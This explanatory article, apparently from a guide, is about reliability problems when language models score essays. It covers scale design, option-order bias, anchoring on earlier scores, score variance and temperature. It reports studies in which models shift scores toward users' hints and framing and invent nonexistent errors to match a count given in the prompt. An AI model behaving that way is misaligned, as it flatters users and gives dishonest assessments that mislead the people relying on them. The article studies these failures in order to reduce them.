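How much scores cluster depends on the model. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had models score solutions to research-level maths problems from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models spread their scores widely, while two Qwen3 models gave mostly scores near 10. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 marked Thai bar-exam essays on a scale with half-point steps. All 15 of its scores in one comparison were either 3.5 or 7.5, although its written reasons were coherent legal analysis. Someone who gets a 7.5 from such a judge learns that the essay passed but very little about how good it was.

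### Labels and the order of the options

If a judge went only by the written descriptions, it wouldn't matter which number belonged to which description. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this by reversing the scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. They then converted the scores back and compared them with the originals. They also ran the normal scale twice, because a judge that seldom repeats its own scores would look inconsistent even if reversing the scale had no effect.

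Reversing the numbers lowered agreement more than two percentage points below that baseline in 30 of 35 combinations of judge and test collection. On news summaries, Gemma 4 31B gave the same score 98% of the time when asked the same question again, but only 81% of the time when the numbers were reversed. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 86% and 82%. Repeating the question alone would therefore make Gemma look more dependable, although the reversal affected it four times as much. Averaging the normal and reversed scores reduced the effect of the scale's direction without reducing agreement with people.

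Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, kept 5 as the best score and changed only how the prompt presented the scale. Listing the description of 5 first and 1 last changed 20% to 24% of GPT-4o's scores and 32% to 46% of those from Qwen3 8B, a much smaller model. Replacing the numbers with the letters E to A changed 18% to 20% of GPT-4o's scores. They didn't measure how often scores change when the same prompt is repeated, so part of this effect is probably run-to-run variation. Most of the changes were by a single point, and GPT-4o's correlation with human scores barely changed and sometimes improved.

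The list of score descriptions resembles a multiple-choice question, and Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that models favour certain positions in the list. They rotated it to put each score in each of five positions equally often, so an unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 28% of the time. Because the favoured position varies between models, no single order is safe for all of them.

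Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference. Averaging scores over ten different orders improved agreement with people. Averaging over three orders gave about 70% of that improvement, while asking ten times with the same order gave only 8%.

Asking for scores on several qualities at once can also change the scores. Xu and colleagues found that moving a quality up or down the list could shift its average score by as much as 0.80 points on a five-point scale. Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* reports similar effects in about a dozen models of the GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash generation, tested at the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. Scores for clarity were about 3.5% lower when clarity came last. One model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when asked only about clarity, but 4 when it scored other qualities too.

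In the same tests, models that had to choose between "Response A" and "Response B" chose B about 61% of the time. Neutral labels such as "ID_123" reduced the preference by 4 to 7 percentage points. With one style of label, telling models to avoid position bias increased their preference for the second option by 5 points.

Padolsey also asked for ratings of how sexist a text was. The average was 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5, but 3.17 on a scale from A to E. Padolsey thinks models learn from sources like star ratings that higher numbers are better, which makes them less likely to give a high number to something bad. The comparison used a single item, so the size of the gap may not be typical. An assistant can easily avoid the problem by scoring an essay's clarity instead of its confusion.

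### Named categories and checklists

After the spelling test, Jolley advised developers to use named categories instead of numbers. Names like "weak", "fair" and "strong" do help the applicant, who won't read them as equally spaced or calculate that a draft has improved by 0.6. But they still form a three-point scale, and a judge can't tell from the names alone where "strong" begins.

The smallest scale, yes or no, loses a lot of information. When the judges in *The Format is the Filter* could only accept or reject, more than three quarters of prompts had several responses tied for first place. If the foundation asked only whether each essay was good, it might get 130 yeses but have only 100 interviews to give.

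A checklist recovers some of the detail by asking several narrow questions and counting the yeses. *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (2026) explains that a narrow question leaves little room for interpretation, and that a judge that misreads one probably won't misread all the related ones. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved research questions in biomedicine, the rank correlation between judge models was 0.35 when they scored answers on a few abstract qualities and 0.82 when they used a fixed checklist for each question. These figures measure the models' agreement with each other, not with experts, and a checklist can produce agreement by leaving out whatever is hardest to judge.

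Checklists aren't always more accurate than a single overall judgement. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), models decided whether reference material supported an answer. On one collection, a single overall judgement was between 1.75 and 7 percentage points more accurate than checking the answer item by item. On another, the item-by-item method did at least as well with every judge. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) recommend trying checklists mainly with smaller models or long lists of criteria, and comparing them with a simpler prompt first.

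The content of the criteria may matter much more than the format. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) judged reports against six hand-written checks, presented as a yes-or-no checklist, a paragraph, or six scores from 1 to 5. All three versions passed between 96% and 98% of the correct reports and caught every flaw. An automatically generated checklist passed at most 4% of the correct reports. With a generic 1–5 scale on which only a 5 counted as a pass, Claude Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Claude Sonnet 56.2% and Claude Opus 79.2%. The models agreed when the criteria were specific, but with generic criteria the result depended mostly on how readily each model awards a 5.

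### Defining five points for clarity of argument

If the foundation wants to score each essay's clarity of argument from 1 to 5, its definition of each point should mention something a reader can look for in the essay, because labels such as "very unclear" and "unclear" only rename the numbers.

It helps to define the quality first. Here, clarity of argument could mean how easily a reader can tell what the essay's main claim is and how each paragraph supports it. The five points might then be:

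| Score | What earns it |
|---|---|
| 5 | The main claim is clear on a first reading, and every paragraph has a clear connection to it. |
| 4 | The main claim is clear on a first reading, but one paragraph has no clear connection to it. |
| 3 | The main claim is clear on a first reading, but two or more paragraphs have no clear connection to it. |
| 2 | The reader has to reread the essay to find the main claim. |
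| 1 | The reader can't identify a main claim even after rereading. |

Every essay fits exactly one row. The judge looks for the main claim first and counts paragraphs only if the claim was immediately clear. The top row states what earns a 5, so the judge has no reason to reserve that score for an imaginary perfect essay.

The descriptions leave out grammar, originality and whether the claim is true. An essay can argue clearly for something false, and a second-language writer shouldn't lose marks on this scale for an awkward phrase that doesn't hide the point. If the foundation also cares about originality, it should write a separate scale for it and use that scale in a separate request, because scoring qualities together can change the scores.

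A twelve-paragraph essay has more chances to lose marks on this scale than a four-paragraph one, so if the essays vary a lot in length, the foundation should use a proportion of paragraphs instead of a count. "Clear connection" is still vague. But if one reader gives a 5 and another a 4, they can find the paragraph they disagree about and discuss it, which they couldn't do with two overall impressions.

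The foundation could add a sample essay for the top point and another for the bottom one. Xu and colleagues tried five changes to their standard prompt. Giving a worked example at each end of the scale reduced the bias toward certain places in the list the most, by about a third.

Descriptions probably help most with qualities that people interpret differently. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that detailed prompts raised the models' agreement with people from 0.910 to 0.941 on toxicity but left it at about 0.96 on sentiment, where people already agreed more with each other. The detailed prompts also included examples and a step-by-step procedure, so the descriptions alone may not explain the improvement.

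Before adopting the scale, two members of staff should each score ten essays with it and rewrite any description they interpret differently. If they still can't agree on what separates a 3 from a 4, they should merge the two points. As with the Dutch readers, closer agreement will not show that the higher-scoring essays come from better students.

### How many points to offer

A scale should have only as many points as the judge can distinguish consistently when it scores the same work again. To find that number, the foundation could have the model score about 50 essays from 0 to 100, then score them again with the score descriptions in reverse order. The foundation should record the range that most of the scores fall into and how much an essay's score changes on average.

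Suppose it then divides the range into steps that are w points wide, and that the average change is m. As long as the changes are smaller than a step, the chance that a boundary falls between an essay's two scores is about m ÷ w. If the foundation will accept one essay in four moving to a neighbouring score, each step has to be four times as wide as the average change:

number of points = range in use ÷ (4 × average change)

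If most essays score between 45 and 95 and the average change is 2.5, the scale should have 50 ÷ (4 × 2.5), or five points. If the average change is 5, the result is 2.5, and the foundation should use two points or improve its descriptions. It could also allow only one essay in ten to move, by replacing the 4 with a 10. The result is only a rough guide because models tend to give scores in multiples of five.

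Changing the order between the two rounds matters. A model can repeat a favourite number perfectly, as Gemma nearly did, without judging the essays more finely. The effective number of levels is a useful second check. If ties are so common that the 0–100 scale effectively has only four levels, the foundation shouldn't offer five points, even if the formula allows it.

An assistant in a chat can't run this test before answering an applicant. A whole number out of ten is about the finest score it could reasonably give, since recent models used the equivalent of only 7 to 10 levels when they had 101 available. That figure doesn't measure how many levels the models could use consistently on repeated scoring, so even ten points may be too many. As a quick check, the assistant can ask itself what the essay would need to move from a 7 to an 8. If it can't say, it has no grounds for choosing between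 the two scores.

A five-point scale is awkward for sorting, though. If the foundation's 200 essays were spread evenly over the five points, 40 would share each score, and the cut-off for interviews would fall in or beside a large group of ties. The foundation can sort by the 0–100 scores, averaged over a few runs with the descriptions in different orders. It can show its staff only the five-point scores, so that they don't mistake a 73 for a better essay than a 72.

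## Keeping irrelevant information out of the score

People usually add something when they paste in an essay. They might say that a teacher gave the draft a 6, that it took three weeks to write, or that the assistant should be brutal. These remarks don't change the essay, so they usually shouldn't change its score. But they can shift a model's score even when the scale is well defined.

### Anchoring

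Anchoring is the pull of a number seen beforehand on a later numerical judgement. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it with a wheel of fortune. As Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) recount in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, participants saw the wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Those who saw 10 guessed 25%, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%. We can express the strength of the effect as a share of the difference between the two numbers:

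pull = difference between the answers ÷ difference between the numbers shown

Here the pull is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 36%. It would be 0% for someone who ignored the wheel and 100% for someone who repeated its number. The usual explanation is that people start from the number they have seen and stop adjusting too soon. Later studies found anchoring in courtroom sentencing and property valuation, even among experts who knew about it and had reasons to be accurate.

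In a chat, the equivalent is "My teacher gave this a 6, what do you think?" Unlike a number from a wheel, a teacher's mark is about the essay, so some movement towards 6 might be reasonable. To test whether models' scores also shift when they shouldn't, researchers have to show them an earlier score that has nothing to do with the work.

### Adding a random earlier score

Kapetanovic and colleagues did this with 20 short texts, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and answers to factual questions. GPT-5.2 wrote them all, with instructions to be "competent but not exceptional". Eight other models scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One version of the prompt gave the judge only the task, the text and the scoring guide. The other added an attempt number, a "prior score" drawn at random from 0 to 3.99, and a note that the text was a revision. The texts were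 the same in both versions, so a judge unaffected by the added information would have given the same average score.

The experiment produced 185,271 valid scores. The table shows how much the added lines changed each model's average score and the share of texts it passed.

| Model | Change in score (0–5 scale) | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
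| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

For all but the last model, scores fell by more than the choice of texts could easily explain, although Llama-3.3-70B's drop was too small to matter. Claude's drop varied a lot between texts, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 1.14 points. A small shift can still change many decisions if the scores are close to the pass mark. For example, Gemma's average score fell about a quarter as far as DeepSeek's, but its pass rate fell further.

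Scores for code reviews fell by only 0.05 points on average, compared with 0.28 for creative writing, 0.32 for summaries and 0.34 for factual answers. A judge can check both code and factual answers, so checkability alone doesn't explain why code scores fell least. The researchers used only five texts of each kind, so the difference may depend partly on which texts they used.

### Is it the number that matters?

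The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the number itself. All the earlier scores were below the pass mark, so it can't show whether a high one would have raised the judges' scores. The extra lines also told the judge that the text was a revision, and next to a failing score this suggests that an earlier version had been rejected. That could be a reason to expect mediocre work, whatever the exact number was.

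Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this more closely with GPT-4.1 and one piece of creative writing. The average score was 5.00 with nothing added, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 when it also gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The probability that the score began with a 5 fell from 93% to almost zero. But an earlier score of 1.0 had practically the same effect as one of 3.9. If the model had been moving its score toward the earlier one, 1.0 should have lowered it more.

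A test on a summary, also with GPT-4.1, had different results. The table shows the average score and the pull under three sets of instructions. The pull here is how much the score rose for each extra point in the earlier score.

| Instructions | No earlier score | Earlier score shown | Drop | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | 0.43 | 27% |
| Analyse each criterion first | 4.46 | 3.83 | 0.63 | 51% |
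| Disregard earlier scores | 4.50 | 4.04 | 0.46 | about 0 |

With the standard instructions, the earlier score clearly affected the new one. Assuming a straight-line relationship, an earlier score of 1.0 led to a new score of about 3.4, and one of 3.9 led to about 4.2, nearly what the summary got with no earlier score. The warning to disregard earlier scores removed this effect, but the model still took off almost half a point whenever the extra lines were there. So the model may both move its score towards the earlier one and subtract a fixed amount because the summary looks like rejected work. The warning did not reduce the total drop, and step-by-step reasoning made it larger.

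These results come from one model and one summary, and the warning worked better on another task. Kapetanovic and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 sort marketing messages into three categories and measured its accuracy against human reviewers' labels. On 219 messages, showing it a wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76% to 68%. With the warning, its accuracy was 74% whether or not it saw the wrong label. An assistant can therefore tell itself to ignore the teacher's 6, but neither it nor the applicant should assume this has worked.

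### Numbers that carry no information

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) ran a cleaner test of whether an irrelevant number shifts a model's answer. They took 100 factual questions with numerical answers and put a sentence about a slot machine before each. The sentence contained either a number or a string of Xs of the same length, and the prompts were otherwise identical. For a question whose answer was 27 days, the low number was 15 and the high number was 49. Four small models chose from nine possible answers, and the answers of all four shifted down after a low number and up after a high one.

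Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, asked six even smaller and older models the original wheel question and several new ones. The new questions matter because a model may have read about the famous experiment in training. Higher numbers mostly shifted the whole probability distribution over possible answers upwards, not just the most likely answer, though the size of the shift varied widely between models.

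Owusu and colleagues also traced the effect inside their models. The number made the matching answer more competitive with the correct one, and low and high numbers acted through nearly the same internal connections. They cite earlier work by two of them, which found that a model's susceptibility depends more on its confidence than on its accuracy. A model with low confidence remains susceptible even when it is right, and a confident model can be unaffected by an irrelevant number even when it is wrong.

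An invented example shows why confidence would matter. Suppose that mentioning the teacher's 6 makes a score of 6 four times as likely relative to every other score. A model that is torn between scores changes its answer:

| Score | Unsure, before | Unsure, after | Confident, before | Confident, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15% | 41% | 1% | 4% |
| 7 | 45% | 31% | 98% | 95% |
| 8 | 35% | 24% | 1% | 1% |
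| 9 | 5% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

The unsure model's most likely score has now dropped from 7 to 6, while the confident model's is still 7. If models are less certain about essays and business ideas than about factual questions, anchoring should be a bigger problem for essays and business ideas.

### When the reasons follow the number

The applicant may also say how many mistakes the teacher found. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 passages containing between three and seven language errors. Some prompts overstated the number of errors by two, and others understated it by two. The models should have reported the same count either way, but the four GPT and Claude models reported between 3.3 and 3.7 more errors after the higher claim than after the lower one. The two Gemini models' counts barely changed.

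A model can invent errors to match a number in the prompt. When asked only whether a passage with four errors had any, GPT-4o found one. When told there were six, it repeated that one and invented five more, including four unwanted spaces that weren't in the text. On another passage, Claude Haiku 4.5 listed 11 errors when the prompt gave no number, but only two when it claimed a low number. An applicant who mentions the teacher's 6 may therefore get a list of faults that the assistant would not otherwise have found, and the list will make the 6 look justified.

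The table compares the pull in these tests. For the slot-machine questions, it adds the shifts after low and high numbers.

| What the judge estimated | Judge | Pull |
|---|---|---|
| African countries in the UN | People | 36% |
| Factual questions after a slot-machine number | Qwen2.5-7B (chat version) | 34% |
| Factual questions after a slot-machine number | Llama-3.1-8B (chat version) | 9% |
| Score for one summary | GPT-4.1 | 27% |
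| Errors in a passage | Four GPT and Claude models | 82–94% |
| Errors in a passage | Two Gemini models | 4–5% |

The high figures for counting errors probably overstate anchoring. Telling a model there are "exactly six errors" and asking it to find them is close to an order, and Yang notes that the experiment can't separate anchoring from following instructions. The low figures for Gemini don't show better judgement either, because both models missed errors whatever they were told. "My teacher gave this a 6" is a weaker cue than "exactly six errors" but a much stronger one than a number from a slot machine.

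### Pride, doubt and authorship

A user who writes "I'm really proud of this" signals that a high score would be welcome. There is little direct evidence on how much a user's pride or doubt changes a score out of ten, so the best guide is how models respond when users hint at an answer to other questions.

*Check My Work?* (2025) simulated students asking five models for help with multiple-choice questions. When a student mentioned a wrong answer, the models were much less likely to give the right one, mostly because they switched to the student's suggestion. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites tests by Laban and colleagues in which asking "are you sure?" after an answer made ten models change 46% of their classifications on average. It also cites evidence that models behave differently when a user gives an opinion as a question rather than a statement, so "Is this an 8?" may get a more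 honest answer than "I think this is an 8."

Advice seems even easier to steer. In one set of tests in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), the model's advice followed the user's framing of the problem at least 93% of the time, even with measures meant to reduce sycophancy. Essay scores have no correct answer to anchor them, so they probably shift at least as easily as factual answers. If an applicant replies "are you sure?" to a 6 and gets a 7, the new score is not better considered than the old one.

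Claims about authorship can also affect a score. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite a study by Germani and Spitale which found that models judged the same text differently when a different source was named. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling a text as the judge's own work or as someone else's biases the judge in both directions. Neither finding shows what happens when a person writes "this is my essay", but an applicant can easily avoid any effect by leaving that out.

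An assistant can overcorrect for all this. In one example from OpenAI's 2025 guidance, a user asks for an opinion on a definition of the electoral college and adds, "I feel like it's kind of bad." Calling the definition great is a failure, and so is agreeing that it is lacking without suggesting anything useful. The approved reply says that the definition is accurate and short, and lists what a fuller one could include. That reply would be just as good if the user had been proud of the definition, and an assistant can usefully test its own answers in the same way.

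### Asking for a harsh score

Some people ask for harsh scoring to avoid flattery. This lowers scores, but not necessarily to the right level. *The Effect of Rubric Language on Essay Scoring Accuracy in LLMs* (2025) rewrote essay scoring guides in a positive or negative tone while keeping their meaning nearly the same. On a scale from 0 to 6, the positive guide raised GPT-4o's and Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores by about 0.2 points relative to human scorers, and the negative guide lowered them by 1.2, equivalent to two points on a scale from 0 to 10. A neutral guide came closest to the human scores, matching about 74% of them exactly.

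The negative wording also affected the models differently. Gemini lowered the scores of middling essays about four times as often as GPT-4o did, so "be harsh" doesn't set the same standard for every model.

A harsh prompt can also change the order of the results. Overton, in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-OSS-120B grade explanations written by four models, including itself, on nine qualities. The first prompt already asked it to be "very critical", yet most averages were above 4 out of 5. Adding three lines that told it to be "harsh but fair" lowered the overall averages by 0.15 to 0.25 points and spread the scores out. For coherence, the other three models' averages fell by about half a point or less, while GPT-OSS's fell from 4.86 to 3.63, which moved it from about level with the others to clearly last.

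Overton describes the wider spread as an improvement because the judge makes more distinctions. It may be, but without human scores we can't tell whether the new distinctions are correct. They might reflect real flaws that the judge's earlier, more polite responses left out, or criticism it produced only because the prompt asked for it.

An applicant who asks for brutal feedback should get blunter comments but the same score. The score can reasonably be lower if the applicant asks to be judged by a real, stricter standard, such as that of a very selective college rather than a typical one. The assistant should then say which standard it is using.

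### Names and other clues to the writer

In an example from OpenAI's guidance, a user asks for a score from 1 to 5 for a proof of the Pythagorean theorem by a student called Mike, and the assistant gives it a 5. If the user then submits the same proof under the name Maria, the assistant must give it a 5 again, and even a 4.5 counts as a violation. The example falls under a rule to consider relevant context and ignore irrelevant details. Neither users nor developers can switch this rule off.

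The rule is right, but one pair of scores can't show whether a model follows it. A model whose scores vary from run to run might give 5 and 4.5 to two copies of the proof with the same name. Someone testing for bias would have to have the model score the proof many times under each name, compare the averages, then repeat this with other names and proofs. They should also use imperfect proofs, because bias can more easily change a borderline score, such as that of an essay between a 6 and a 7, than the score of a correct proof.

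As with résumés, removing the name still leaves the writing. Shaw (2026) made versions of student answers with grammar errors, informal language or non-native phrasing while keeping the content equally correct, for 180 answers in all. Two open-weight models graded them from 1 to 10 with explicit instructions to judge only the content, but style still affected the marks. Whether this is unfair depends on what the score is for, since an informal phrase shouldn't lower a mathematics mark but might lower a mark for writing.

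A personal statement is harder still, because the writer's background is often its subject. The foundation can replace a name with "the applicant", but it can't remove the village from an essay about growing up in one. It can only tell the judge what to score, such as how clearly the essay makes its point, and check the scores afterwards for differences between groups.

### When an earlier score is evidence

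Ignoring a teacher's mark completely can also be a mistake, because the teacher may know the question, the mark scheme and what other students wrote. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge research suggesting that earlier scores can help human raters use a scale consistently when their own ratings are noisy. The scores in their own study were random, so their results can't show whether models use real marks sensibly.

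If the assistant and the teacher are both estimating the same thing, and their errors are independent, the best combination is a weighted average:

combined score = (wA × assistant's score + wT × teacher's score) ÷ (wA + wT)

Each weight is 1 divided by the square of that judge's typical error. Suppose the assistant would give the essay an 8 on its own and the teacher gave it a 6. If they are equally accurate, the combined score is 7. If the teacher's typical error is half the assistant's, the teacher gets four times the weight, and the score is 6.4.

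This works only if the assistant's score is independent. If the teacher's 6 has pulled the assistant's score from 8 to 7, averaging the two gives 6.5 instead of 7, because the teacher's opinion has counted twice. The applicant, who sees a 6 and a 7, will also think the two judges nearly agree. Someone who asks for a second opinion already has the first, so a score influenced by it is less useful to them, even if it is slightly more accurate.

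The assistant seldom knows how accurate the teacher is, whether the 6 was for this draft, or whether it was out of ten. It can ask, and it can keep the two judgements separate by giving its own score first and then discussing what might explain the difference. If the teacher used a marking scheme the assistant hasn't seen, and the teacher's mark decides the student's grade, the assistant should tell the student to give the teacher's comments more weight.

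Other essays that the teacher has marked are much safer to share, because they show the assistant how strict the teacher is without revealing what the teacher thought of this draft.

### How to get an independent score

The safest method is to score the essay before the earlier number comes into the conversation. An assistant can't do this by putting its own score at the top of its reply, because a language model processes the whole message before it writes a word. The separation has to happen earlier:

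1. **Start a new conversation.** Earlier drafts, scores and complaints stay in the old one and can affect later scores. If the assistant remembers things between conversations, turn that off too.
2. **Send only what bears on the score.** That includes the essay, the question it answers, the word limit, the intended reader and the scoring guide. Leave out the writer's name, who wrote it, how long it took, what anyone else thought of it and how you feel about it.
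3. **Ask neutrally.** "Score this essay from 1 to 5 using the descriptions below" is better than "Is this any good?" or "Tear this apart."
4. **Write the score down, then mention the earlier one.** The assistant can now help explain the disagreement, but any new score it gives is no longer independent.

The applicant should repeat these steps for each new draft. A chat that contains "Draft 1: 6 out of 10" followed by a revision looks a lot like the prompts that lowered scores in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment, so an improved draft could score lower than it deserves.

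Developers can automate this by having the model score the essay against the guide in one request and compare that score with the teacher's in a later one. A program that grades the foundation's 200 essays should also send each one in a separate request, since Valencia-Clavijo cites studies in which a model's earlier ratings influenced its later ones. An assistant that can hand tasks to a fresh copy of itself can do the same during a chat by passing on only the essay and the guide.

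Often the applicant has already mentioned the 6 and wants an answer now, so none of this is possible. The assistant should then disclose the problem in a sentence: "I've seen your teacher's mark, so my score may lean towards it. You can get an independent score by pasting the essay into a new chat without the mark." It should base its score on passages it can quote, so that the applicant can check whether the faults are real. If the developer of an automated system can't remove an earlier score either, they can run some test essays with a low earlier score and again with a high one, and measure how much the assistant's score changes.

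### People who see the model's score first

A model's score can influence people just as an earlier score influences a model. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave teachers student work with a deliberately wrong score and asked for their own mark. According to Silicon Canals, 1,339 teachers in Greece took part, each with an exercise from their own subject. The suggested mark was always 5 out of 10, but some teachers saw work that deserved an 8 (four of five answers correct) and others saw work that deserved a 2 (one correct). The experimenters told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI had.

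The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that when a suggested mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI ended up further from the fair mark than those who didn't, a difference of 22%. When the mark was too generous, thinking it came from an AI had no significant effect.

The experiment compared two labels and had no group that marked the work without a suggested score, so it doesn't measure how much the 5 itself influenced the teachers. The wheel experiment and later studies of experts give good reason to expect some influence. The teachers could also count right and wrong answers in the exercises, which a reader can't do with an essay, so a reader who sees "AI score: 5" has less to check it against.

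This matters to the foundation because it plans to have staff check the model's work. If staff tend to leave harsh AI scores in place, their check may not help a strong applicant whom the model marked too low. Staff should read the essay and record their own score before the software shows them the model's. If the two scores are far apart, another person should read the essay without seeing either.

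Even the selection of essays can reveal the model's scores. If staff receive only essays that the model scored near the cut-off, they will know before reading that each one is supposed to be borderline. Including a few that the model scored very high or very low prevents this, and also shows whether staff agree with those scores.

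## Repeating the score to see how far it moves

An assistant may give the same essay different scores in response to identical requests. The simplest way to find out how much the scores vary is to repeat the request several times and compare them.

### Measuring the spread

An applicant can do this in a few minutes:

1. Write one request containing the essay, the question it answers and the scale, and don't change a word of it.
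2. Paste it into a new conversation each time.
3. Do this at least five times with the same model and settings.
4. Write down every score, including any that look odd.

Suppose the scores are 7, 8, 7, 6 and 7. The average is 7, and the standard deviation measures how far a typical score falls from it:

s = √(sum of squared differences from the average ÷ (n − 1)) = √(2 ÷ 4) = 0.7

A model that gives an essay a 7 only 80% of the time would still give it five 7s in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), so five identical scores wouldn't show that the model always gives a 7. The foundation can get a firmer estimate of s by scoring 50 essays twice each and taking the square root of half the average squared difference between the two scores. If half the essays get the same score twice and the other half get two scores one point apart, s is 0.5.

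Repeating a request shows only how much one model's scores vary. A different model, or a newer version of the same one, may give different scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured all three kinds of variation on real students' work. Twelve models each marked 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam, three times, using the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000.

| What changes | Effect on the mark (0–1,000) | Equivalent out of ten |
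|---|---|---|
| Nothing, the same model marks again | Standard deviation of 43 | 0.4 |
| The model | Standard deviation of 64, and 219 between the harshest and the most lenient | 0.6 and 2.2 |
| The version of the model | Average moves by 19 to 133 | 0.2 to 1.3 |

### How much one model varies

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight models three times each on the same material with the same settings. In one task, the models decided whether a summary was consistent with the article it summarised. In another, they chose the better of two chatbot conversations or called a tie. The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how closely each model agreed with itself. Like QWK, which is used for essay marks, alpha is 1 for identical answers and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers commonly ask for at least 0.8.

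| Model | Checking summaries | Comparing conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen gave the same verdict all three times on only 61% of the conversation pairs. The models also rated summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. They were least consistent about fluency, perhaps partly because nearly all machine-written summaries are fluent, so there are few real differences to rate.

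These models are now old, but newer work finds the same problem in similar tasks. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that rerunning an unchanged test of chatbot answers moved the overall score by about a point but changed the outcome for 21.2% of the prompts. A developer who looks only at the overall score would hardly notice those changes. But an applicant has only one essay, so a change in its score can't be averaged out by changes in others.

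Models answer narrower questions more consistently. In *ListQA* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B graded lists of facts, and between 86% and 90% of the answers got the same score in all five runs. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) repeated its judgements five times with random sampling turned down as far as possible, and agreement never fell below 95.5%. Scoring an essay is more like choosing between two conversations than checking a list, so the less stable results are probably the better guide.

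### Turning the randomness down

Developers can usually control the random draw with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Lower temperatures therefore favour the most likely token, and at temperature 0 the software always picks it. The table applies this to the model from the first section, for which 7 and 8 were both likely scores.

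| Score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15% | 6% | 0% |
| 7 | 45% | 58% | 100% |
| 8 | 35% | 35% | 0% |
| 9 | 5% | 1% | 0% |

Temperature 0 doesn't always make scores constant. *Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026) had five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) score answers ten times each at temperatures 0 and 1. They rated each answer's relevance, accuracy and completeness from 0 to 1, and completeness varied most. At temperature 0, Gemini's scores became almost constant and GPT-4o's became steadier, but the setting made little consistent difference to the Claude models' scores. The material came from one company's internal question-answering system and is private, so nobody else can rerun the test. Workplace answers are also quite different from application essays.

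Claude models can also score more consistently than others. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* rescored 15 pieces of exam marking three times at temperature 0. The average standard deviation was 0.00 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.39 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Whether a model gives the same score again seems to depend on the model and task, and perhaps on the provider's servers, so developers have to measure it for the system they use.

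Repeating a request can produce a different score because servers process many users' requests together. The size of the batch can change the order in which a computer adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. If 7 and 8 are almost equally likely, that tiny difference can determine which score the assistant gives.

### Why a repeatable score can be further from the truth

Even if temperature 0 removed all the variation, the model would always return its most likely score, which may not be its best estimate. Suppose a panel of readers gives an essay 7.5 on average, and a model gives 6 with a probability of 40%, 8 with 30% and 9 with 30%. At temperature 0 it always gives 6, which is off by 1.5 points. A random draw is off by only 1.2 points on average, and the average of many draws would approach 7.5.

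Haldar and Hockenmaier looked for this effect in the summary-checking task. The table shows how often the models agreed with human labels, giving equal weight to consistent and inconsistent summaries.

| Model | One random run | Majority of three runs | No random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

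Switching off sampling by setting the temperature to 0 lowered agreement with people for all three models, but only by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points. These drops are no larger than the standard deviation between ordinary runs, so they are weak evidence that temperature 0 does harm. The evidence for combining several random runs is somewhat stronger, since the majority vote raised agreement by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

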